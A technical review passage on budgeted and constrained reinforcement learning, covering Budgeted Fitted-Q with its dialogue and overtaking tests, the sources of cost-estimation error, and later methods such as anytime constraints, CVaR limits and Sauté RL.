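Smaller units would fix the first update but not the later ones. After five updates, the car can incur a total cost of 1 in two ways. It can overtake now and never again, for an estimated reward of 2.42, or follow now and save its budget for later, for an estimated 2.16. Because the rewards differ at equal cost, this Q-function is outside the set in any units. The updates still converge to the right values in this example, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

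Leurent later stated the theorem more cautiously, claiming only that T brings any two functions in the set strictly closer together, without giving a fixed factor by which the distance shrinks. Since L can be arbitrarily close to the limit, γ(L + 1) can be arbitrarily close to 1, and no single factor below 1 covers the whole set. Capping L at a smaller number would restore a fixed factor, but the updates would then have to stay within an even smaller set.

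Another reviewer asked when to avoid the method, given that convergence isn't guaranteed. Carrara and colleagues expect the updates to converge when Q* is smooth, but say they could diverge when its slope is too steep. As a precaution, they suggest L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights to encourage smoother functions. This can reduce sharp jumps in a learned Q-function, but two actions with equal costs can still earn different rewards, and forcing their estimates together would make the estimates less accurate.

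Carrara and colleagues also report that the updates converged in their experiments. One was a driving task in which the reward was proportional to speed and only driving in the oncoming lane had a cost. Speeding up and slowing down in the car's own lane can therefore have equal costs but different rewards. This violates the theorem's condition, so something else must explain the convergence in this task.

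## Budgeted Fitted-Q: learning all budgets from data, 2018 to 2019

Budgeted Fitted-Q (BFTQ) applies the budgeted Bellman operator to recorded transitions, much as Fitted-Q does with the ordinary operator. It learns two functions, Q_r and Q_c, that cover a range of budgets. Carrara and colleagues presented a first version based on regression trees at a workshop in 2018, and a deep-learning version in 2019. In *Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems optimization with user adaptation*, Carrara (2019) reports creating the algorithm, running the early tests and, with Leurent, developing the 2019 method of collecting data.

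The goal of the 2018 paper was to learn from recordings alone, because finding the right penalty λ for each budget requires a simulator or live trials. Its example of a changing budget is a drone swarm on a reconnaissance mission, where each drone should take fewer risks as the swarm shrinks.

### Finding the best mixture

For every record in every round, BFTQ has to solve the greedy problem from the previous section, which means finding the best mixture of augmented actions within the budget.

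Carrara and colleagues illustrate the solution with a small deterministic problem with no discounting. The agent chooses between two routes. One gives a total reward of 10 at a cost of 2. The other leads to a further choice, between a total reward of 2 at a cost of 1 and 11 at a cost of 3. On a graph of reward against cost, the three plans are the points (1, 2), (2, 10) and (3, 11).

| Budget | Best policy | Expected reward |
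|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always (1, 2) | 2 |
| 1.5 | (1, 2) or (2, 10), with equal probability | 6 |
| 2 | Always (2, 10) | 10 |
| 2.5 | (2, 10) or (3, 11), with equal probability | 10.5 |
| 3 or more | Always (3, 11) | 11 |

A realistic problem has hundreds of points in each state, one for every combination of an action and a next budget. The 2019 version finds the best mixture in three steps:

1. Discard the dominated points. The highest reward here is 11, available at a cost of 3, so any point that costs more than 3 is useless.
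2. Keep only the upper frontier of the convex hull, the string stretched over the points from above. For example, an agent that takes the second route with a budget of 2 can toss a coin at the further choice, for an expected reward of 6.5. The point (2, 6.5) is below (2, 10), so it drops out.
3. Find the two neighbouring frontier points whose costs lie on either side of the budget β, and mix them so that the expected cost is exactly β. If β is at least the cost of the last point, choose that point every time and leave the rest of the budget unspent.

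If the two neighbours have costs q_c¹ and q_c², the probability of choosing the more expensive one is

p = (β − q_c¹) / (q_c² − q_c¹)

With a budget of 1.5, this is (1.5 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0.5, as in the table.

Solving the greedy problem never requires mixing more than two choices. The problem is a small linear program whose two conditions are that the probabilities add up to 1 and that the expected cost is at most β. As with the linear program for a constrained MDP, the number of conditions limits how many probabilities need to be nonzero, here to two. Carrara and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating the greedy problem as a one-step constrained MDP and applying Beutler and Ross's theorem.

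The two choices should also be neighbours on the frontier. With a budget of 2.5, mixing (1, 2) with (3, 11) would earn only 8.75, because the line between them passes below (2, 10).

The pseudocode published in 2018 swaps the two probabilities, which makes no difference at a budget of 1.5 but would raise the expected cost to 1.75 at a budget of 1.25. The 2019 version has the right probabilities but assumes that at least one choice fits the budget. If errors in the learned costs put every choice slightly over budget, the pseudocode, read literally, returns the choice with the highest reward, whatever its cost. A cautious implementation would return the lowest-cost choice instead.

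### One round of learning

A stored record contains a state s, an action a, a next budget β_a, a reward r, a cost c and the next state s′. Each round has four steps:

1. Evaluate the current Q_r and Q_c at s′ for every action and every budget level on a grid.
2. Use the convex hull to find the best mixture with an expected cost of at most β_a.
3. Compute two regression targets from that mixture.
4. After doing this for every record, refit Q_r and Q_c to the targets, with s, a and β_a as inputs.

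If the mixture chooses the point (q_c², q_r²) with probability p and the point (q_c¹, q_r¹) otherwise, the targets are:

reward target = r + γ[(1 − p) q_r¹ + p q_r²]

cost target = c + γ[(1 − p) q_c¹ + p q_c²]

Suppose a record has a reward of 1, a cost of 0.5 and a next budget of 1.5, and its next state is the starting point of the example above. With γ = 0.9, the reward target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and the cost target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85.

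As in Fitted-Q, each round extends the planning horizon by one step. In the 2019 tests, Carrara and colleagues ran 11 rounds for dialogues of up to 10 turns and 15 rounds for 15-second drives. Leurent's stopping rule is to end when two successive estimates differ by less than some tolerance. But the updates may never converge, so a program also needs a maximum number of rounds.

The budget doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action, so a program can reuse one record with many next budgets. The 2018 version does this with every record. This adds little computation, because the convex hull at s′ doesn't depend on β_a and the program computes it only once. In 2019, Carrara and colleagues copied each record across 11 budgets in a simple maze test, but not in the dialogue and driving tests.

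### From four regressions to one network

The 2018 version fits four functions in each round: Q_r, Q_c, and two policy functions, which give the probability of each action and the next budget to pair with it. Carrara and colleagues added the policy functions because they expected that solving the greedy problem at every step of a live run would be too slow for time-critical uses. Once training ends, the agent can discard Q_r and Q_c and get its action and next budget from the policy functions.

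This shortcut adds errors, because regression averages the probabilities and the budgets separately. Suppose the expected cost of a risky action equals its next budget, and the alternative has zero cost. In one training example, the best plan takes the risky action with probability 0.2 and a next budget of 1. In a similar example, it takes the action with probability 1 and a next budget of 0.2. Both plans have an expected cost of 0.2. Averaging them gives a probability of 0.6 and a next budget of 0.6, for an expected cost of 0.36.

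The 2019 version fits only Q_r and Q_c. At each step of a live run, the agent builds the convex hull for its current state, draws one of the two augmented actions, carries out its ordinary action and keeps its budget for the next step. This takes very little time with a few hundred points.

The new version also doesn't rely on the shape of the learned functions. The 2018 paper derives its solution by drawing a line that touches the value curves of two actions, which assumes that each curve is concave and increasing. A trained network may produce curves that break this assumption. The 2019 version uses a convex hull, which exists for any set of points, and its proof covers any estimates of Q_r and Q_c.

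A single neural network now computes both functions, using the same hidden layers for reward and cost because features such as the distance to an oncoming car help to predict both. Carrara and colleagues expect this sharing to speed up learning. The network takes the state and the next budget as inputs and outputs a pair of values, Q_r and Q_c, for each action. With five actions, one evaluation produces all ten outputs.

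The budget is a single number, while the state in the driving task has 28, which give the position and velocity of up to seven vehicles. The budget might therefore have too little influence on the network, so it first passes through an encoder, an extra layer that turns it into several numbers. Carrara and colleagues suggest an encoder as wide as the state, and used 50 units for both dialogue and driving. The 50 numbers make up a larger share of the next layer's input, although they contain no more information than the budget itself. The experiments did not test how much the encoder helps.

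Training minimises the sum of the squared errors in the reward and cost estimates. If rewards were in the hundreds and costs below 1, the network could greatly reduce this sum by improving only its reward estimates, leaving its cost estimates inaccurate. The settings for all the 2019 tests include reward normalisation, which probably reduces this problem.

### The cost of computing a round

The driving test used 10,000 records, five actions and 101 budget levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each next state therefore has 5 × 101 = 505 points, one for each pairing of action and budget level. Covering all the records requires running the network on about a million combinations of state and budget, which gives about five million pairs of Q-values. A graphics processor can do this in one large batch.

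The program then computes 10,000 convex hulls, one for each record. It uses the Graham scan, a standard method that sorts the points and sweeps through them once, removing any point where the boundary would bend inwards. The number of operations for n points grows in proportion to n log n. With 505 points, that is about 505 × 9 ≈ 4,500 operations per record, or 45 million per round, ignoring constant factors. Plain Fitted-Q only has to find the largest of five values for each record, so it needs about 50,000 operations for the same step.

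Carrara and colleagues call this step the main bottleneck, but it is easy to split across processors. Once the network has evaluated every next state, the records' hulls do not depend on one another, so each processor can compute the targets for a share of the records. The program then combines the targets and refits the network. Doubling the number of processors roughly halves the time spent on the hulls but does not speed up the refitting.

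The total also depends on the number of rounds. The 2019 paper estimates this as proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Leurent instead uses log_γ(ε(1 − γ)), the number of rounds ordinary value iteration needs to reach an accuracy of ε. With ε = 0.01, that is about 66 rounds. But this formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes a contraction and the budgeted operator is not one. The driving test stopped after 15 rounds, or about 680 million operations for the hulls.

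### Collecting data at every level of risk

BFTQ can learn from any batch of records, but the batch has to cover both cautious and bold behaviour. Copying a record across many budgets does not add this coverage, because the copies contain the same states and actions. If every recorded car overtook whenever it could, the data would contain little about long stretches spent behind a truck.

The usual way to gather data for Fitted-Q is ε-greedy exploration. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, which falls over time, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. If "best" means the highest reward, the agent soon spends most of its time in rewarding but risky situations, and the data contain little information about how to act on a small budget.

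Carrara and colleagues replace this with risk-sensitive exploration:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a budget uniformly from the whole range, so that small budgets come up as often as large ones.
2. At each step, with probability ε, draw an action and a next budget at random. Otherwise, use the current BFTQ policy for the current state and budget.
3. Store the record and continue with the next budget.
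4. After a set number of episodes, rerun BFTQ on all the data so far and continue with the improved policy.

The 2019 tests divided the data into ten such batches. The policy doesn't change within a batch, so many simulated episodes can run in parallel. In a maze with one safe and one risky corridor, described in the next section, this method did better than ordinary exploration at low budgets.

In step 2, the agent draws its random choices from a probability distribution in which the average next budget is at most the current budget. Without this restriction, the agent might give itself budgets it could never have under the rules, and many records would concern combinations of state and budget that a trained policy would never reach.

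The restriction doesn't make exploration safe, however, because it leaves out the immediate cost of the action. A car with a budget of 0 could still overtake at random, as long as its next budget was also 0. The method gathers data for many levels of risk, but an exploratory run can cost well over its starting budget. This is acceptable in a simulator but would be a serious problem on a real road.

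### How the estimated cost can be wrong

Carrara writes each round as two operations. The first computes targets from samples, and the second replaces them with the closest function the regression model can represent. Each operation introduces its own errors, and so does the grid of budget levels.

The grid mainly affects reward. If it missed the point (2, 10) in the three-point example, the program would mix (1, 2) with (3, 11), and an expected reward of 6 would seem to require a cost of 1.89 instead of 1.5. The mixture's expected cost would still equal the budget, so with accurate Q-values a coarse grid wastes some of the budget but doesn't exceed it. This fits a 2018 result in which BFTQ earned slightly less than the penalty method at the same cost in larger test worlds. Carrara and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the budget grid and the fitted policies.

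Sampling can make the estimated cost too high or too low, because each record shows only one of the possible next states. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 1, and the batch contains 50 attempts. There is a 60% chance that none of them incurs the cost, which makes the estimate 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is 0.02, twice the true value. These errors shrink with more data, but rare costs need the most data and are often the most important.

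Regression adds errors even when the targets are accurate. A network tends to smooth out sharp changes, such as the point where a slightly larger budget makes overtaking possible, so it can underestimate the cost on one side and overestimate it on the other. Carrara and colleagues found that most network settings made little difference, but regularisation strength was decisive in the dialogue task.

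The errors can lead to overspending on average even if they are as often too high as too low, because the agent chooses a plan more often when its cost is underestimated. In the three-point example, suppose the network estimates the cost of the third plan as 2.6 instead of 3. With a budget of 2.3, the agent mixes the second and third plans equally, for a true expected cost of 2.5, which is 0.2 over budget. If the estimate is too high by the same amount, at 3.4, the agent chooses the third plan only 21% of the time, and the true expected cost is 2.21, which is 0.09 under budget.

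The training targets can leave out this overspending. When the budget limits the mixture, the program chooses p so that the expected cost in the next state is exactly β_a. The cost target is then c + γβ_a, which excludes any amount by which the mixture's true cost exceeds β_a. The excess can also build up over a run. If the estimated costs are 0.01 too low at every step, total overspending reaches about 0.08 after 15 steps with γ = 0.9.

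Both versions exceeded their budgets in some tests. In a small world in 2018, the average cost was about 0.05 above the budget for budgets up to 0.3. In the 2019 driving task, the network also underestimated costs, and Carrara and colleagues name sampling and the network's approximation as possible causes. A designer can correct for the gap by setting a lower budget, but measuring the gap directly means running the policy, which again requires a simulator or live trials.

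## Tests in dialogue and driving, 2018 to the present

Carrara and colleagues tested the 2019 version of BFTQ in three simulations: a maze with a safe and a risky corridor, a spoken dialogue system that fills in a form, and a car that overtakes on a two-lane road. They used the maze to compare two ways of collecting data, and the dialogue and driving simulations to compare BFTQ with policies trained on fixed penalties.

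| | Corridors | Dialogue | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest episode | 9 steps | 10 turns | 15 seconds |
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Recorded transitions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs (random seeds) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Test episodes behind each average | 1,000 | 1,000 | 150 |

The datasets are small. The car makes about one decision per second, so 10,000 transitions amount to less than three hours of driving.

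### Two corridors

The maze measures 7 by 6 cells, but the agent's position is continuous and random noise disturbs every move. One corridor has high rewards and high costs, while the other has low rewards and no cost. The outermost cell of each corridor has its largest reward, so an agent has to explore the corridor to its end to find that reward.

Carrara and colleagues compared ordinary ε-greedy exploration with risk-sensitive exploration, which starts each episode with a random budget. The ordinary method, which ignored cost, collected most of its records in the risky corridor, and a BFTQ policy trained on those records did badly at low budgets. Risk-sensitive exploration covered both corridors and led to a policy that did well at every budget. As the budget rose, this policy took the risky corridor more often. Carrara and colleagues note that a deterministic policy couldn't make this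 gradual change, because it would have to pick one corridor or the other.

The two methods differed in training as well as exploration, since the network went through the data 1,000 times per round with risk-sensitive exploration and 5,000 times with the ordinary method. Each method also had only four training runs. Still, the missing records are a convincing explanation, because regression cannot recover the rewards of a corridor that the agent hardly visited.

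### Ten penalty policies against one budgeted policy

The baseline in the dialogue and driving tests was a set of ten policies. Each was trained with ordinary Fitted-Q to maximise reward minus λ times cost, using a different value of λ, so the policies ranged from bold to cautious.

To find which λ suits which budget, a designer has to run every policy in the set, measure its average cost and plot cost against λ. Carrara and colleagues point out that costs vary so much between runs that an accurate calibration curve takes many simulations. BFTQ is meant to replace the ten trainings and the calibration with a single training.

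Training one budgeted network doesn't always take less computation than training ten penalty networks. The budgeted network had four times as many weights between its hidden layers as each penalty network. In the dialogue test, every network went through the data 5,000 times per round, so the budgeted network needed a tenth as many passes as the ten penalty networks together. In the driving test, the budgeted network was set to make 5,000 passes per round and each penalty network 400. Over 15 rounds, the total was 75,000 passes for the budgeted network and 60,000 for the ten penalty networks together. The saving in driving therefore has to come from skipping the calibration.

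In both tests, BFTQ earned almost as much reward as the penalty policies at the same cost, and its results varied less between training runs. The published confidence intervals describe this variation, not how far a single conversation or drive might go over budget.

The small gap in reward also suggests that the budgeted operator lost little reward in these two tasks by assigning the same budget to every possible next state. A fixed penalty doesn't have this restriction, so the penalty policies should have been clearly ahead if the restriction had lost much reward. Carrara's thesis acknowledges the restriction, describing BFTQ as optimal only for a restricted class of policies and calling control over each next state's budget "crucial" for going further.

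Carrara and colleagues did not compare BFTQ with Constrained Policy Optimization or any other constrained deep-learning method of the time. Each of those methods handles only one threshold, but a comparison at two or three fixed budgets would have shown how much reward or reliability is lost when one policy covers every budget. A comparison with Boutilier and Lu's algorithm on a small finite problem would have directly measured the loss from the shared budget.

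### Filling in a form by voice

The dialogue system has to fill three slots, such as the area, price range and food type for a restaurant booking. It can ask the user to say each value or enter it on a numeric keypad. In the simulation, the system misunderstands 60% of spoken answers. Keypad entries are always right, but each time the system requests one, there is a 25% chance that the user hangs up. The system earns a reward if it completes the form without errors within ten turns, and it incurs a cost if the user hangs up.

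With no discounting, the expected cost is the share of users who hang up, so a budget of 0.2 allows one user in five to hang up. Asking for all three slots by keypad would make 58% of users hang up (1 − 0.75³). Asking for each slot once by voice would make nobody hang up, but all three answers would be right only 6% of the time (0.4³).

The system's only information about whether it has understood an answer is a simulated confidence score between 0 and 1. Correctly understood answers tend to score higher, but a misunderstood answer still scores higher than a correctly understood one in about 28% of random pairs. Because the system misunderstands most spoken answers, even a score of 0.62 means only a 57% chance that it understood the answer correctly.

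BFTQ's average cost stayed within every budget in this test. The cost was probably easy to learn because it depends only on how often the system asks the user to use the keypad.

Carrara and colleagues published two sample dialogues from the same trained policy, one with a budget of 0 and one with a budget of 0.5. Both dialogues failed. The system had three slots to fill, which we will call area, price and food. With a budget of 0, it never used the keypad. It asked for the food six times, usually because that slot had the lowest score, and for the price twice. It asked for the area only once and misheard the answer, but the answer's score was 0.62, so it didn't ask again. On the tenth and last turn, it read the form back with the wrong area.

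With a budget of 0.5, the system began with four spoken questions, then asked for the price on the keypad and read the form back. The user rejected it. The system next asked for the food on the keypad, although it already had the right value, and the user rejected the form again. The area was wrong in this dialogue too, with a score of 0.68. The system finally asked for the area on the keypad, and the user hung up.

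Three keypad requests together have a 58% chance of losing the user, above the budget of 0.5. The policy may still be within its limit, because the budget applies to the average over all dialogues and many of them need fewer requests.

The simulated user answered the same spoken question six times with no risk of hanging up, and would have been as likely to accept a third keypad request as a first. Real callers would behave differently, so a policy that is safe in this simulation might lose many users in practice. A real system's cost would also have to reflect the annoyance of repeated questions.

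### Overtaking on a two-lane road

The driving test used highway-env, a simulator that Leurent wrote for research on driving decisions. The car is on a road with slow vehicles ahead and oncoming traffic in the other lane. The two to six other vehicles start at random positions and speeds. The agent picks one of five manoeuvres: move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Separate controllers steer and brake. The reward is proportional to speed. Each second in the opposite lane adds 1/15 to the cost, so a car that spent the whole 15-second drive there would have a total cost of 1 before discounting.

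Carrara and colleagues describe the behaviour of the trained policy at three budgets:

- With a budget of 0, the car stays in its own lane and drives slowly.
- With a budget of 0.2, it sometimes overtakes the vehicle in front and then quickly returns to its lane.
- With a budget of 1, it moves into the opposite lane at once, drives as fast as it can and swerves to avoid oncoming vehicles.

These descriptions come from animations of sample drives, but the measured averages are less reassuring. With a budget of 0, the average cost was about 0.1, or 1.5 seconds per drive in the opposite lane if we ignore discounting. Because a cost can't be negative, staying within this budget required never entering that lane, so some drives must have broken the limit.

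Carrara and colleagues attribute the excess to underestimated costs. Another possible cause is the flaw in the published pseudocode, which, read literally, ignores cost when every choice looks over budget. A network rarely outputs a cost of exactly 0, so every choice could often look over budget when the budget is 0. If the experimental code followed the pseudocode here, even slight overestimates of cost could have sent the car into the opposite lane.

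Whatever the cause, the operator can't correct the excess in the usual way, by lowering the budget, because the budget is already 0. If the car must never enter the opposite lane, a rule that blocks the manoeuvre would be more reliable than a learned budget. The result also weakens the case for skipping calibration, since an operator could have found the excess only through test runs.

### What discounting and short episodes change

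Carrara and colleagues describe the driving budget as the largest proportion of time that the car may spend on the wrong side of the road. This description would be exact with γ = 1, as in the other two tests. But the driving test uses γ = 0.9, so a second in the opposite lane at the start of the drive counts over four times as much as one at the end. A budget of 0.2 should allow three seconds in that lane whether they come at the start or the end, but with discounting it allows three at the start or eight at the end.

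Discounting also lowers the largest possible cost. A car that spends all 15 seconds in the opposite lane has a discounted cost of 0.53, so budgets from 0.53 to 1, nearly half of the range in the driving test, impose no limit. The average cost of 0.1 at a budget of 0 is also worse than it looks, because it is almost a fifth of the maximum.

Setting γ = 1 avoids these distortions, but it works only because the episodes end.

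The short episodes also help explain why the updates converged in the dialogue test. The system's state includes the fraction of the ten turns it has used, so each exact update settles the values for one more turn, working back from the last, and 11 updates cover the whole dialogue. This doesn't depend on the slope condition for contraction, so convergence here is weak evidence that BFTQ would converge in a long or endless task. The argument doesn't apply directly to the corridors or the road, where the state doesn't include the time, and regression errors can invalidate it in any of the three tests.

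### Lane time as a stand-in for danger

The cost in the driving test is time spent in the opposite lane, which is only loosely related to the risk of a crash. Each second in that lane adds the same cost whether the road is empty or the car is heading straight at another. Hitting the slow vehicle in front adds no cost if the car is in its own lane. Two policies with the same average cost could therefore have very different crash rates, and Carrara and colleagues report rewards and costs but no crash rates.

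Time in the opposite lane is easy to measure and explain, and it occurs in many drives, while crashes may be too rare to estimate from a few thousand records. A designer could keep lane time as the training cost and count crashes separately in the test drives. Without that count, the results show that an operator can adjust how much the car uses the opposite lane, but not how safe each setting is.

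The small set of manoeuvres also limits what the tests can show. BFTQ's network has a separate pair of outputs for every action, which is practical for five manoeuvres but impossible for a continuous steering angle. A designer would have to divide the range of angles into steps, and each step adds points to every convex hull the program computes.

### What the two theses add

Carrara's and Leurent's theses both repeat the three tests. Carrara's adds an experiment with a dialogue system that learns from scratch with each new user. Such a system makes many mistakes in the first conversations, and the user may give up, so Carrara proposed letting a safe policy make some of the early decisions. At each step, the system chose at random between the safe policy, an exploratory one and the policy it was learning.

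The test used a simpler form-filling task in which each user had a different probability of hanging up when asked to use the keypad. Carrara wrote two policies by hand. When the confidence score was below 0.5, the safe policy repeated the question by voice, while the unsafe one asked the user to answer by keypad. Ten simulated users each had 1,000 dialogues with the system, and Carrara ran the experiment ten times.

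The two versions differed slightly in how often the dialogues succeeded, but not in a score that also penalised long dialogues. Starting with the safe policy kept users on the line but didn't speed up learning. Carrara suspects that the model of how users hang up was too simple and proposes a better one. Because the handwritten policies showed no clear advantage, Carrara did not try budgeted ones, so the experiment doesn't test BFTQ.

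The methods in Leurent's thesis for learning to drive by trial and error, which include BFTQ, are far from ready for real roads. On very simple tasks, they needed about 50,000 interactions, or 15 hours of driving, and the cars had about 2,000 collisions, roughly one every 27 seconds. Leurent calls this kind of exploration among human drivers "morally inconceivable" and looks to simulators and recorded driving data instead. A later section covers policies with adjustable limits trained on recorded data, including some for driving tasks.

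### Driving research in 2026

Driving researchers still use fixed limits on average cost. The comparison methods in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) solve a constrained MDP with one constant threshold. Other 2026 papers keep a limit but change what the cost measures or how the limit applies during a drive.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) deals with a car that has to avoid an obstacle ahead. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the set of states from which a vehicle can still stay out of danger. The paper uses a learned version of this safe set to define a cost between 0 and 1 based on what may happen next. This cost can rise before a crash becomes unavoidable and, unlike lane time, can differ between an empty lane and one with a car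 approaching. The paper also gives the cost its own discount factor, so a designer could weigh later dangers more heavily without changing how the agent values reward.

A learned safety scale makes the limit harder to interpret. An operator can picture a car spending 20% of its time in the opposite lane, but a total of 0.2 on the learned scale means little until someone has tested it. The limit is also fixed during training, so this method has no equivalent of BFTQ's budget input.

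*Brain-SAD* (2026) criticises existing constrained methods for assigning costs to states and actions by a fixed rule. Some of these methods also take the boundary of the permitted region from earlier recordings and keep it unchanged throughout training. The paper argues that this can make the car's actions unstable or rewards unreachable, and that the car then learns little about handling collisions. It proposes a constraint that adapts to the consequences of each action. BFTQ's adjustable budget lets the operator change how much cost is acceptable, but BFTQ still measures cost by a fixed rule of the kind *Brain-SAD* criticises.

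*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the limit while the car is driving. A separate program, called a shield, checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one if it fails the test. The limit for the next step is

limit = g × (budget − cost so far) / (steps remaining)

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. Unlike BFTQ, the shield subtracts the costs that the car has actually incurred. For example, with a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step in light traffic. If the car has used 8 units by the halfway point, the limit drops to 2/50 = 0.04, and in traffic where g is 0.5 it drops to 0.02.

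Because the budget appears only in the shield's formula, an operator could change it without retraining the policy. The policy would still propose the same actions, however. The shield would block more of them under a tighter budget, but loosening the budget couldn't make a cautious policy propose riskier actions.

Spreading the budget evenly over the remaining steps also suits some costs better than others. In the overtaking task, a budget of 0.2 for 15 seconds gives a limit of 0.013 for the first second, but one second in the opposite lane costs 0.067. A shield that compared these two numbers would block every attempt to overtake until only three seconds remained, even in light traffic. BFTQ lets the car use its whole budget on one early manoeuvre, but it controls only the average cost over many drives.

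## Budgets that may never be overspent, 2022 to 2026

A limit on average cost lets single runs go well over budget, as happened with about a third of the customers in Boutilier and Lu's 2016 simulation. For some costs, that makes the limit useless. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of fuel: a car that has run out can't drive on what it would have had left on an average trip. They require that

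P(c_0 + c_1 + ⋯ + c_t ≤ β at every step t) = 1

A budget that may never be overspent is an almost-sure constraint, meaning that the probability of overspending is zero. The limit applies to the running total at every step because some steps, such as a stop to refuel, can have negative costs. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking the final total is enough.

### One budget, two kinds of limit

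The earlier example offered a choice between a safe action and a risky one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. If the average cost may not exceed 1/2, the agent can choose by coin flip and earn an expected reward of 5. If no single run may cost more than 1/2, the agent can never take the risky action and earns nothing. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that strict enforcement can rule out the best policy.

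Under the strict limit, raising the budget to 0.99 leaves the reward at 0, but raising it to 1 increases the reward to 10. McMahan and Zhu prove that a tiny change in the budget or the costs can make the best value jump like this. They also prove that the agent never needs to act randomly under a strict limit. Everything a random policy might do must fit the budget, so the agent can take the most valuable of those options every time.

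A strict limit doesn't always reduce the reward. For the car behind the truck with a budget of 1, overtaking at once and never again is optimal under an average limit. It costs exactly 1 in every run, so it also meets the strict limit.

The agent needs to remember what it has spent. Suppose it has two steps, a budget of 1, and a gamble that earns 1 and costs either 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that tracks its costs can gamble once, and then again if the first gamble cost 0, for an expected reward of 1.5. An agent that doesn't track them can safely gamble only once, for a reward of 1.

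Finding the best policy under a strict limit is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two strict limits, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. The difficulty depends on how finely the designer measures cost. If every cost is a whole number and the budget is 20, only 21 totals are within the budget. McMahan and Zhu's method adds the running total to the state and solves the result as an ordinary MDP.

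### Limits on the worst runs

A designer can also choose a limit between these two. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. Suppose the budget is 20 and, of 100 equally likely runs, 90 cost 2, eight cost 10 and two cost 40.

| What the limit applies to | Cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all runs | 3.4 | Yes |
| Average of the worst 10% | 16 | Yes |
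| Average of the worst 5% | 22 | No |
| Every run | 40 | No |

With a fraction of 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. As the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the cost of the worst possible run. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give a formula that doesn't require sorting the runs. In terms of the total cost C and the worst fraction q, it is

CVaR = min over ν of: ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / q

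For the worst 10% in the example, ν = 10 gives the minimum. Two runs in 100 exceed 10 by 30 each, so the average excess over all runs is 0.6, and the minimum is 10 + 0.6/0.1 = 16.

Small fractions are hard to estimate. With 100 sampled runs, an estimate for the worst 1% depends on a single run.

### A budget that records what is left

The budgeted policies of 2019 choose their next budget regardless of what the agent has actually spent. In ProSh, the policy also chooses, proposing a budget for each action. If the average is too high, a shield shifts some probability to the action with the lowest estimated cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) contrasts such budgets with a running record that only realised costs can change.

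Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") uses a record of this kind. The remaining budget z starts at β, and after each step it becomes

z′ = (z − cost) / γ

The division by γ adjusts for discounting, since a cost one step later counts for less. A car that starts with a budget of 1 and overtakes has nothing left, so it can't overtake again. A car that starts with 0.5 can't overtake at first. But if it spends nothing for seven steps, its budget grows to 0.5/0.9⁷ = 1.05, enough for one attempt. Sootla and colleagues didn't discount costs in their own tests, so there the budget could only fall. (Some offline methods, a subject of the next section, also keep a budget in the state. In a deterministic environment, Brahmanage and Kumar's rule reduces to this same update.)

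Sauté RL also changes the reward:

- If z ≥ 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward.
- If z < 0, it receives −n at every step, where n is a large number.

The next values of s and z depend only on the current s, z and action, so the pair (s, z) is a valid state for an MDP. The limit is now part of the reward, so the agent has no separate constraint to satisfy and no λ to adjust. With a finite n and bounded rewards, the result is an ordinary discounted MDP that standard algorithms can solve. Its Bellman operator is a contraction, unlike the budgeted operator of 2019. Sootla and colleagues wrote the method as a wrapper around the simulator that adds z to the agent's observations and changes the reward, so the learning algorithm needs almost no changes.

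If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a finite expected score would stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite n converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. For any fixed n, however, the agent can still accept a small risk of overspending. With n = 200 and 50 steps left, overspending lowers the score by about 10,000 points, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of overspending lowers the expected score by only about one point, which a larger gain would outweigh.

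The threshold is the starting value of z, so an operator can change it after training. Even training with a single budget of 60 covers smaller budgets, because the remaining budget shrinks as the policy spends. To cover a wider range, Sootla and colleagues drew a random starting budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode. They tested the policies on balancing a double pendulum with budgets of 40 and 80. Policies trained only at 60 did about as well as policies trained for each budget but overspent in a few runs. The policies trained on random budgets kept to the limits more reliably.

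### How strict the trained policies were

Sootla and colleagues trained each method five times and ran each trained policy 100 times in most tests. In a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, they added Sauté to three standard algorithms, and all three stayed within the budget in every run. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the methods with a learned λ each exceeded it in some runs.

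On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40 and n = 100, the average cost was 37.7 and the 95th percentile was 39.7, so the policy used most of its budget. When the team removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the policy left much more of the budget unspent and performed worse, because it no longer had information about the remaining budget and had to be cautious all the time.

The next table gives results measured during training for a robot arm that must avoid a region and a simple robot that must reach a goal. All the methods are based on TRPO.

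| Method | Arm, budget 10: average cost | Arm: 99th percentile | Goal, budget 20: average cost | Goal: 99th percentile | Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 | 2.89 |
| Learned λ | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 | 2.96 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 | 2.93 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 | 2.90 |
| Sauté | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.77 |

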